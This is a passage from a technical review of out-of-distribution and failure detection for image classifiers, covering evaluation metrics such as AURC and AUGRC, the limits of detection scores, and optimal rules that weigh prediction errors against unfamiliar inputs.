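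The benchmark is narrower than "whatever the cause" implies. Jaeger and colleagues list three sources of failure, namely mistakes on familiar inputs, covariate shift and new classes, and they didn't test adversarial inputs. When they tested new classes, they also removed the network's mistakes on familiar images to keep the focus on the new classes. In the example above, this would drop the 40 misread familiar images. The benchmark therefore shows how a score handles each cause separately, but not how it handles familiar mistakes and new classes in the same stream. Li, Sha and colleagues test that combination with their pair of scores.

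### Out-of-model-scope detection

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues reach much the same view from research on safety-critical systems such as drones. They define a network's scope as the inputs it classifies correctly, and call the task of flagging all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection.

They argue that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary, although new classes are the clearest case. At successive levels of brightness, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, and any cut-off between familiar and OOD brightness would be arbitrary. An attack that causes only a few extra mistakes raises the same difficulty.

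One study simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the true outlier labels, to measure how much it would help. The study ran 54 tests with two networks, pairing three familiar image collections with new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. The detector missed the networks' errors on familiar images, so the median share of errors it caught was below 93% for new classes and lower still for covariate shifts and attacks.

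These figures depend on the mix of inputs. If we leave the blurred images out of the earlier example, a perfect detector of new classes catches only 100 of 140 failures (71%), because new classes are rare in that mix and mistakes on familiar inputs make up more of the failures.

The choice of label also affected which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects inputs that fall outside. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the networks' errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs.

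Adopting the failure label also led to a small improvement in this detector. A network can misclassify some of its own training images, and including them makes the boxes larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

### Model-specific detection

OOD researchers disagree about whether detectors should reject every covariate-shifted image or networks should handle them all. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) treats both policies as special cases of the failure label. Rejecting all shifted images and accepting all familiar ones is right if the network misclassifies every shifted image and no familiar one. Accepting both kinds is right if the network classifies them all correctly. A real network misclassifies only some shifted images, so the detector should reject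 those and accept the rest.

Their results for ImageNet-R, a collection of images showing ImageNet classes in other styles, show the effect of ignoring this. They set an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos, then counted how many ImageNet-R images it accepted. CLIP is a vision-language model, used here without further training on ImageNet. The last column follows from the other two, because a network can't have more correct answers among the accepted images than in total.

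| Network | Accuracy on shifted images | Shifted images accepted | Accepted and wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 36.2% | 71.6% | 35.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 60.6% | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 77.6% | 94.1% | 16.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 version | 87.7% | 96.1% | 8.4% |

The last network ranks worst when judged by the outlier label, because it accepts almost every shifted image. But it also classifies most of them correctly.

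Averly and Chao compared five scores on a range of ImageNet networks. MSP was best at catching mistakes on familiar images with every network, and generally best at separating right from wrong answers on shifted images. No score was clearly best on images from new classes.

They also changed how the threshold is set. OOD researchers usually set it to accept 95% of all familiar images, including those the network misclassifies. Accepting 95% of only the correctly classified images allows a stricter threshold, because misclassified images tend to have lower scores. For every score, this change reduced the share of new-class images accepted, and MSP improved the most.

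*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives further evidence that OOD detectors reject useful predictions. It tested seven detectors at a threshold that rejects 75% of images from new classes. All seven rejected far more correct predictions on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

Later researchers have adopted the term "failure". *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines failure detection as accepting only correctly classified images from known classes, and notes that covariate shift makes known and new classes harder to tell apart. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compares a detector of a network's mistakes with 19 other methods on several shifted versions of ImageNet.

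### Right answers by luck

The failure label counts a lucky guess as a success. Suppose 40 photos are too dark for anyone to make out, and the cat–dog network gets 20 of them right. The 20 errors are labelled failures and the 20 correct guesses successes, although no detector could tell the two groups apart. A detector that rejects all 40 is then scored as raising 20 false alarms.

This is less of a problem because users care about averages. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, accepting the 40 photos gives a total loss of 20 and rejecting them gives 8, so the cautious detector still scores better under the failure label. Luck makes the label noisy for a single image, but the noise averages out over enough images.

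*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) gives a medical version of the objection. A covariate shift can hide the visual cues needed for a reliable diagnosis, even though the correct label is one of the known classes. The paper argues that a network should not be expected to generalize to such images, so a detector should reject them. In a large enough test, the failure label will usually support rejecting them, since a network without the relevant cues will often be wrong.

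The objection is stronger when a network answers correctly for a bad reason that happens to hold throughout the test. If all the cats in the test photos are on sofas, a network that recognizes sofas will appear to recognize cats. Each of these answers would count as a success under the failure label, and averaging over more such photos would not reveal the problem.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion for aircraft that addresses this. It also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but defines it differently from Guérin and colleagues. An input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if it is correct. Engineers first have to identify the features,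 which is much harder than checking answers against labels.

### Attacks that fail

A security team may want to know about an attack even if the network gave the right answer. In Guérin and colleagues' adversarial tests, the networks still classified many of the attacked images correctly. Flagging such an image counts as a false alarm under the failure label, even though it alerts the team to an attacker whose next attempt may succeed. Stateful detection depends on such warnings, because the network may answer many of an attacker's preparatory queries correctly.

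Part of the adversarial field already uses something close to the failure label. In Tramèr's definition, a robust detector may either reject an altered photo or classify it correctly, so it doesn't have to notice the alteration. The failure label therefore fits a defender who wants to protect the predictions, but not one who wants to find the attacker.

Adversarial inputs also make a shared benchmark harder to build. An adaptive attacker produces different images for each detector, so each detector faces its own set of failures. AURC was meant to account for differences in network accuracy, but it can't correct for differences in how hard each attacker tried.

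### Flaws in AURC and a proposed remedy

AURC did not remain the common measure for long. Traub and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who wrote the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, found that AURC can give the worse of two systems the better score.

The cause is the heavy weight AURC gives to confident mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 predictions, ranked from most to least confident. A mistake at rank t adds 1/t to the error rate when the top t predictions are accepted, 1/(t + 1) when one more is accepted, and so on. Averaged over all 1,000 cutoffs, a mistake in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one in 500th place. It adds only twice as much to AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the size of the whole test set.

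On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared DeepGamblers with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and ranked its mistakes better, but dropout had the better AURC. A few very confident mistakes caused this. Of 446 mistakes, four were among the most confident 27% of predictions. The images with the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring errors in the labels.

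AUGRC can't produce such a reversal, because it depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

Raising either accuracy or the AUROC for failure detection always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. In the example with 1,000 images, where accuracy is 83%, AUGRC is 0.014 for a perfect failure detector, 0.037 for a perfect outlier detector and 0.085 for random confidence scores.

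The new measure, AUGRC, changed the ranking of methods but not the benchmark's main finding. Traub and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested consistently beat MSP, though adding Monte Carlo dropout to MSP improved it in most settings. Researchers have not settled on AUGRC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses it only as a secondary measure and relies mainly on the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. According to Traub and colleagues, the excess AURC has the same flaws as AURC and still depends on the network's accuracy.

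Any single measure also depends on the mix of inputs in the test. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests this with four scores computed from the logits of one network, including MSP and energy, on ImageNet photos with 15 types of corruption. In nearly all comparisons, the leading score still led, or trailed by less than 0.01, after an unfavorable change in the proportions of the corruption types. But those photos all belonged to known classes. On CIFAR-100, MSP was better for ordinary and corrupted images and the Mahalanobis distance was better for two of the three sets of new classes, so the choice between them could depend on how often new classes appear.

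## The case that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different questions

A detector should flag images of new classes under either the failure label or the outlier label, so the only question for these images is whether anything in the network shows that their class is new. Li and colleagues at New York University argue in a position paper that an ordinary classifier can't be relied on to show this.

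Li and colleagues want the probability that a photo came from a different distribution, and they argue that scores based on logits or features don't estimate it. The cat–dog network lowers its training loss by learning features that separate cats from dogs. Its training data contains no airplanes, so learning a feature that responds to wings would not lower the loss. They argue that a cleverer formula for the score won't help if the network never learned the relevant information.

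### Features that training didn't reward

In their simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', presumably because recognizing an animal is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

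To see whether this also happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". They took the features of four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from OOD ones, then tested it on further images from the same collections. A real detector has no such OOD examples to learn from. The oracle still made errors on hard collections such as ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from classes in a larger version of ImageNet that don't overlap with the 1,000 known ones. They call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error.

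"Oracle" is too strong a name, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But the oracle also had an unrealistic advantage. Lee and Kang found that such classifiers partly learn to recognize a particular collection, so an oracle would probably do worse on new classes from other collections.

Real detectors perform much worse than the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD images differ from familiar ones only by a shift of 3 in one feature. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.97 when computed from that feature alone, but only about 0.67 when computed from all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift.

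Li and colleagues tested this by keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for vision transformers it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required OOD images, and the chosen directions did not transfer to other collections.

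*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings with other data. The table compares a linear classifier trained on familiar data and labeled OOD examples with the best of three detectors fitted only on familiar data. The first four rows are types of scanned document, and the last is a topic from an online discussion forum.

| Class left out of training | Best detector, AUROC | With OOD labels, AUROC |
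|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Forms | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| Scientific documents | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| Posts about Mac hardware | 0.60 | 0.882 |

The gap is modest for most of the documents and large for the forum posts. Balachandran also shows how a faulty test can exaggerate the problem. One detector first scored 0.326 on memos, but the network's training data had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. With memos removed from training, the detector scored 0.911.

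### Doubt about the label

Scores based on logits can go wrong in two ways, because familiar images can be ambiguous and unfamiliar ones can look clear-cut.

Many ImageNet photos show objects from several of the known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photos and confirmed that networks were less certain about them than about other familiar images. The AUROC for separating these photos from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. A supporter of failure detection might not mind, because ImageNet counts only one label per photo as correct. The network's answer on such a photo is therefore more likely to be marked wrong, which makes its uncertainty useful.

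The opposite error, high confidence on unfamiliar images, is harder to excuse. Networks were about as confident on images of striped textures as on familiar images, although "striped" is not an ImageNet class. With maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD collections. The average was also above 60% for the energy score and two other logit-based scores.

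Li and colleagues report similar results for text, but one of them depends on what counts as an error. They used a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, it accepted about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift. Under the failure label, accepting an example is therefore a mistake only if the model misclassifies it.

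### Larger networks and broader training

Larger networks do better on ImageNet-OOD. With the MSP, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, accepted 77% of OOD images, while ViT-G/14, the largest network Li and colleagues tested, accepted 56%. The best logit-based score for ViT-G/14 lowered this to 45%. But the oracle's error for ViT-G/14 was still over 5%, and Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces this error extremely slowly.

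Rozumnyi and colleagues later got a better result than that trend suggests. They tested EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of their 21 scores accepted 18.8% of the OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.962. An ordinary detector on this network did better than the oracle did on ViT-G/14, where the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The "irreducible" error depends on the network and can disappear when the network learns other features.

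However, EVA02-L had an advantage because its training included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, those trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet were also much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their accuracy on the known classes was almost the same. This fits their argument that a network needs to have learned about more than the known classes. It also means the argument applies to fewer networks, since many in use today have had such training.

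Rozumnyi and colleagues tested vision-language models, which are trained broadly, and found that their features contained most of the information needed to detect unknown classes. But using that information required knowing which unknown classes to look for.

### The argument from unlimited data

The obvious Bayesian reply is to ignore uncertainty caused by ambiguous images and use only epistemic uncertainty. A network trained on many cats and no airplanes should have higher epistemic uncertainty for an airplane than for a cat.

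Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not measure unfamiliarity. More data leaves fewer plausible versions of the model. With unlimited photos of cats and dogs, only one version would remain, and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input, including airplanes, which would still be unfamiliar.

In the one-weight example of the Bayesian method of Kristiadi and colleagues, confidence far from the data leveled off at 0.977. Four times as much data would typically halve the weight's standard deviation and raise this limit to 0.99997. Li and colleagues tried the method on a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a network with fixed weights.

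But detection doesn't necessarily get worse when uncertainty shrinks. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so if more data halves the uncertainty for every input, the AUROC stays the same. The thought experiment applies only at the limit, where all the values are tied at zero, so we can't conclude from it what happens with a finite amount of data.

Kirsch (2024) varied the size of models instead of the amount of data in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, and found that detection can get worse or better as disagreement falls. In one experiment, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured how much the groups disagreed. Larger groups disagreed less, because their averages approached the same prediction, and they gradually became worse at detecting photos of house numbers. In another, Kirsch trained ensembles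 of wider and wider networks on handwritten digits. Disagreement fell again, but the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly.

### How far the Bayesian replies succeed

Whether more data removes a Bayesian model's uncertainty everywhere depends on its prior, which specifies which functions are plausible before any data is observed. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) describe two extremes in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. In one, the prior allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region can show which function is right, and the model is then certain everywhere, however unfamiliar the input.

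The other extreme is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, a model in which an observation says a lot about nearby inputs and very little about distant ones. After one noise-free observation, the share of the original variance that remains at distance r is

1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is a chosen length scale. At half a length scale from the observation, 22% of the variance remains, and at three length scales 99.99% does. D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty of such a model as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. In practice, more photos of cats and dogs would hardly reduce its uncertainty about a distant airplane, so the argument from unlimited data has little force against it.

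Standard neural networks don't have this kind of prior. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide ReLU networks, for which they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly, and found that the uncertainty didn't follow the density of the data. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. Priors that keep uncertainty high away from the data can also make predictions worse. On periodic data, a periodic prior had about half the test error of the RBF prior (0.014 against 0.029), but it was confident far beyond the training data.

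The most developed reply comes from Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They accept that no amount of familiar data can teach a network the right labels elsewhere, and ask which prediction is safest if those labels could be anything. Suppose the network gives "cat" 90% on an unfamiliar input. If the right label turns out to be "dog", its Brier score is 1.62. Predicting 50/50 guarantees a score of 0.5 either way, so the safest prediction is to give every class the same probability. When the network doesn't know whether an input is familiar, the best prediction is a mixture:

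chance that the input is familiar × usual prediction + chance that it is unfamiliar × equal probabilities

This is also the formula that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived for outlier exposure. It shows that uncertainty about the label can reflect unfamiliarity, but it largely supports Li and colleagues' point, because it requires the chance that the input is familiar, which training on labels doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues at Google approximate that chance by distance from the training data. They use spectral normalization to keep distant inputs apart in feature space and a Gaussian process as the last layer. This improved OOD detection over other single-network methods. But distance in feature space is one of the quantities that Li and colleagues criticize, and it can't reveal a difference that the features don't capture.

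Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, defend using aleatoric uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. People asked whether a photo of a radio shows a cat or a dog can only guess. The creators of a data set usually keep a photo only if several people agree on its label, so a photo that people would disagree about is probably out of distribution. If each of ten people has a 98% chance of saying "cat", the chance that they all agree on a label is about 82%, compared with 0.2% if each chooses at random between the two.

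This gives a principled reason to treat uncertainty about the label as a sign that no label fits. But ImageNet contains photos with several valid labels, so such filtering is imperfect, and a network won't necessarily be uncertain where people are. Wang and Aitchison's network, trained on simple two-class data, made confident predictions almost everywhere except near the decision boundary until they added outliers to the training data. With outliers, their method separated CIFAR-10 from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.904 for a Bayesian network trained without them and 0.933 for ordinary outlier exposure.

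### Why density is not enough

A generative model estimates the density of familiar data directly, which seems to avoid these problems. Such models can fail in practice. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density would not measure the chance that an input is OOD, because that chance also depends on how common such inputs are among OOD data.

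In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is calculated assuming that half of all inputs are OOD.

| Input | Density among familiar inputs | Density among OOD inputs | Chance that it is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 12% |
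| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 88% |

The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar inputs, but −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 probably isn't. Ranking inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855. The best possible ranking, which scores larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar, gives 0.921. A model that wrongly places the familiar data around −10 also reaches 0.921, because its density falls steadily as the input increases across the range that actually occurs. An inaccurate model of the familiar data can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true density does.

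Li and colleagues found the same effect with ImageNet features. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with a trivial one, the underlying model fitted familiar data less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

The correct ranking uses the ratio of the two densities, and Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio as the principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But computing it requires a density for OOD inputs, which nobody knows in advance. If OOD inputs in the example had a mean of −2 instead, treating larger numbers as suspicious would score 0.079 rather than 0.921, while ranking by familiar density would still score 0.855. If OOD inputs came equally from both sides, ranking by familiar density would be the best possible method. So density can be a sensible choice when there is no reason to expect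 one kind of OOD input over another.

Density also depends on distinctions that users may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds would assign a much lower density to an ordinary dog than to an ordinary cat.

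### The cost of training on outliers

The remaining option is to train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, adding a third class for everything else and training it on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

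Outlier exposure had a different drawback. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 with outliers from part of ImageNet. The outliers helped the second network detect most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy was more than 10% lower than the first network's on covariate-shifted images, such as blurred photos and photos of the same classes from other sources. Teaching a network to be unsure about a wide range of images can evidently also make it unsure about unusual images of the known classes.

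The experiment used a small network, one set of outliers and one weight on the outlier loss, so the drawback may differ in other settings. It still matters for a hospital that wants its network to work on scans from a new machine. The second network would score better than the first on a benchmark that measures only the detection of new classes.

### OOD scores as a check on predictions

Another position paper, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, recommends using these detectors to check a network while it runs, not to recognize new classes. A score could then be useful without estimating the probability that an input is OOD, as long as it tends to be worse on inputs that the network handles badly.

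This agrees with the advocates of failure detection and removes some of the objections. Flagging an ambiguous ImageNet photo or accepting a blurred cat that the network classifies correctly is no longer a mistake. But it doesn't help with the dogs that a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could hardly tell from cats. Every answer the network gives for a dog is wrong, and a run-time check based on the same features would miss most of these errors.

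## Whether one score can catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs

Even a detector with perfect information has to weigh uncertainty about the label against uncertainty about where the input came from. The classifier may mislabel the puppy photographed from behind, and it confidently gives the fox a label that cannot be right. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best way to weigh the two uncertainties, and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule in a slightly different form.

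### The optimal rule for mixed inputs

Suppose every input is either familiar, so that one of the known classes is correct, or OOD, so that every answer is wrong. The rule uses three quantities:

- e is the chance that the network's answer is wrong if the input is familiar.
- r is the odds that the input is OOD, meaning the chance that it is OOD divided by the chance that it is familiar.
- k is the loss from accepting an OOD input, on a scale where accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input has a loss of 1.

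Odds of r mean that the input is familiar with probability 1/(1 + r) and OOD with probability r/(1 + r). The expected loss from accepting it is therefore

(e + k r) / (1 + r)

and the detector should reject the input when this exceeds the loss from a rejection, c. The table uses k = 1 and c = 0.2.

| Photo | e | r | Expected loss if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.059 | accept |
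| Less familiar photo | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.27 | reject |
| The less familiar photo, where OOD inputs are ten times rarer | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.078 | accept |

The last two rows describe the same photo and the same network. The decision changes because r depends on the place of use as well as the photo:

r = (share of OOD inputs / share of familiar inputs) × (density among OOD inputs / density among familiar inputs)

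The rule can be rearranged to reject an input when the weighted sum e + (k − c) r is greater than c. If there are no OOD inputs, r is zero and this is Chow's rule. If errors on familiar inputs do no harm, only r matters and the rule is pure OOD detection. With k = 1, the rule ranks each input by the chance that it is familiar times the chance that the answer is right if it is familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product as the score.

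Each deployment therefore has an ideal score, but that score can rank inputs differently from one deployment to another. Suppose one photo has e = 0.15 and r = 0.01, and another has e = 0.05 and r = 0.1. Accepting the first has a higher expected loss than accepting the second, 0.158 against 0.136. If OOD inputs become twice as common, the losses become 0.167 and 0.208, so the second photo is riskier to accept. A score that ignores the share of OOD inputs can't be optimal in both deployments.

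### Limits instead of losses

Few users can put a number on k. Franc and colleagues also consider a user who instead sets limits, for example that the detector must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. Within those limits, the user wants the fewest errors among the accepted familiar inputs. The best score is again a weighted sum, this time of e and the ratio of the two densities, and the limits determine the weight. The share of OOD inputs doesn't affect this score, because each limit applies to one group separately.

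They illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Three known classes are centered at −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3, where the classifier makes few mistakes. All the distributions are known, so each score can take its ideal value.

| Score | AUROC, familiar against OOD | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| e alone | 0.76 | cannot meet the limits |
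| Density ratio alone | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| Sum with a fixed weight | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Sum with the best weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The density ratio is the best possible OOD detector, but it lets through the most errors of the three scores that meet the limits. It would still tie for first in a benchmark that reported only the AUROC for OOD detection.

### Why r cannot be learned from familiar data

Labeled familiar photos are enough to estimate e, and a well-calibrated network already provides an estimate as 1 minus the MSP. But r also depends on the density of OOD inputs, and the training data contains no such inputs.

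Narasimhan and colleagues proved that relying on the MSP alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the network's probabilities are perfect. Suppose one photo has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9% a dog and 1% a cat. An ideal cat–dog network divides all its probability between cat and dog, so it gives "dog" 90%. A second photo has a 60% chance of showing a dog and 40% a cat. The first photo has the higher MSP, but with k = 1 the expected loss from accepting it is 0.91, compared with 0.4 for the second.

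In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved a more general result about learning. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, given enough examples, it gets as close as one likes to the optimal rule with high probability, whatever the distributions are. No algorithm that sees only familiar examples can do this unless it has only one detector to choose from.

For example, suppose we install the cat–dog network in two places, one where foxes turn up and one where rabbits do. The training photos are the same, so the algorithm must return the same detector for both, although the best detector for each place is different.

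The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible kind of OOD input, but a score can still succeed when the OOD inputs fit an assumption built into it. For instance, if the density of OOD inputs were the same everywhere, r would depend only on the density of familiar inputs, which is learnable. Every OOD score computed from familiar data alone relies on some assumption of this kind, usually an unstated one.

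### Learning r from deployment data

The other way out is to collect inputs from the place of use, without labeling them. Both groups train a second classifier to tell these from the training inputs, which gives an estimate of

density among deployment inputs / density among familiar inputs = (1 − π)(1 + r)

where π is the share of OOD inputs. If π is 20%, a photo that is certainly familiar has a ratio of 0.8, and a photo with a ratio of 1.04 has r = 0.3. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π from a set of photos known to be familiar, because for these the ratio is simply 1 − π.

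How well this works depends on whether the unlabeled sample contains the same kind of OOD input as the test. Narasimhan and colleagues compared 11 methods with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, using a joint risk that counts both errors and accepted OOD images. Their learned estimate had the lowest risk on five of seven collections when the kinds matched, although only a tenth of the unlabeled sample was OOD. When the kinds differed, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, and versions that used no OOD data often did better.

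### SIRC

Researchers had combined two scores before anyone derived the optimal rule. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) starts from the observation that improving a detector's OOD detection can make it worse at the joint task. The paper compares the energy score with the MSP on a network for 200 ImageNet classes, using iNaturalist images as OOD data. Energy separated OOD images from familiar ones better, but it did so by giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was worse at finding errors and no better at separating OOD images from correct predictions.

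Their method, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), keeps the MSP as the main score and multiplies the remaining doubt by a factor:

(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ))

Here s is a second score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the negative of the residual that ViM uses. Its standard deviation on familiar data is σ, and a is three standard deviations below its average on that data. The factor is 1.05 for an average familiar input, 2 for an input three standard deviations below that average, and 8.4 for one five below. A doubt of 0.05 therefore becomes 0.05, 0.10 or 0.42, respectively.

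Multiplying can leave the doubt low when the network is confident. If the network gives a fox a 99% probability of "dog", a factor of 8.4 raises the doubt only from 0.01 to 0.084. A familiar puppy with an MSP of 0.55 still gets a much higher doubt of 0.47. The optimal rule adds unfamiliarity instead, so it can reject an unfamiliar input however confident the network is.

Xia and Bouganis considered a weighted sum but rejected it because, on their data, it lost too much of the separation between right and wrong answers. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the sum is optimal for the true values of e and r. A residual only roughly approximates r, so a sum may not be the best way to use it.

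The experimental results are also mixed. On ImageNet, Narasimhan and colleagues used the same residual in an additive rule and got a lower joint risk than SIRC on five of eight OOD datasets, but a higher risk on the other three. In a 2026 comparison by Li, Sha and colleagues, the additive rule and SIRC performed almost equally well. Both were slightly better than the plain MSP on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet.

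### An extra class for the unknown

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) identify three faults in the common practice of rejecting every input whose unfamiliarity score exceeds a threshold and classifying the rest. The system can reject a slightly unusual photo even if it is easy to classify. It also assigns each rejection a probability of 1, so its probabilities are badly calibrated. Finally, the unfamiliarity score may be on a scale unrelated to that of the logits.

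Their method, U2C, turns the unfamiliarity score into the logit of an extra class:

1. Compute the score for a fresh set of labeled familiar images.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "unknown".
3. Fit a curve that converts the score into a logit, so that a softmax over all the classes predicts the new labels as well as possible.

For the cat–dog network with logits of 2 and 0, adding a logit of 0.92 for "unknown" gives probabilities of 0.68 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.23 for "unknown". The odds of "unknown" against the known classes are 0.3, so both e and r can be computed from this softmax. If both were correct, the optimal rule for k = 1 would be to reject inputs whose most likely known class has a low probability.

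But the "unknown" images in step 2 are all familiar. U2C in effect relies on the assumption that real OOD inputs will look like more extreme versions of the oddest 5% of familiar images, and it has no data on how common OOD inputs are. The assumption can be useful, since Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report better results than the usual practice on a range of ImageNet tests. However, a fox with ordinary dog-like features would still get a low extra logit.

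### Two scores with two thresholds

The system of Li, Sha and colleagues applies a separate threshold to each score instead of merging them, and uses the MSP as the score for errors. This is easy to explain to a user, but it differs from the optimal rule when an input is somewhat doubtful in both respects. With limits of 0.2 on both e and r, the system accepts an input with 0.19 for each, although its expected loss is 0.32 when k = 1.

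To evaluate such pairs, Li, Sha and colleagues extend two existing measures. The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that the network classified correctly, with recall, the share of familiar inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test contains 1,000 familiar inputs and the system accepts 900 inputs, of which 750 are familiar and correctly classified, precision is 0.83, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.79. DS-F1, where DS means "double scoring", is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of familiar inputs, so for each share DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

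This table compares the MSP alone with the best of 18 second scores, chosen separately for each number in the table. F1 is multiplied by 100 and AURC by 1,000.

| Familiar data and new classes | F1, MSP alone | F1, best pair | AURC, MSP alone | AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4 | 67.7 | 202 | 196 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0 | 59.2 | 368 | 313 |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6 | 70.7 | 241 | 226 |
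| ImageNet, far | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98 | 77 |

The second score lowers AURC by 15% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet when the new classes are very different from the known ones. When they are similar, it lowers AURC by only 3% and 6%, and F1 hardly changes. This may be because the features of a new class can closely match those of a known one, as Li and colleagues at New York University found for dogs and cats.

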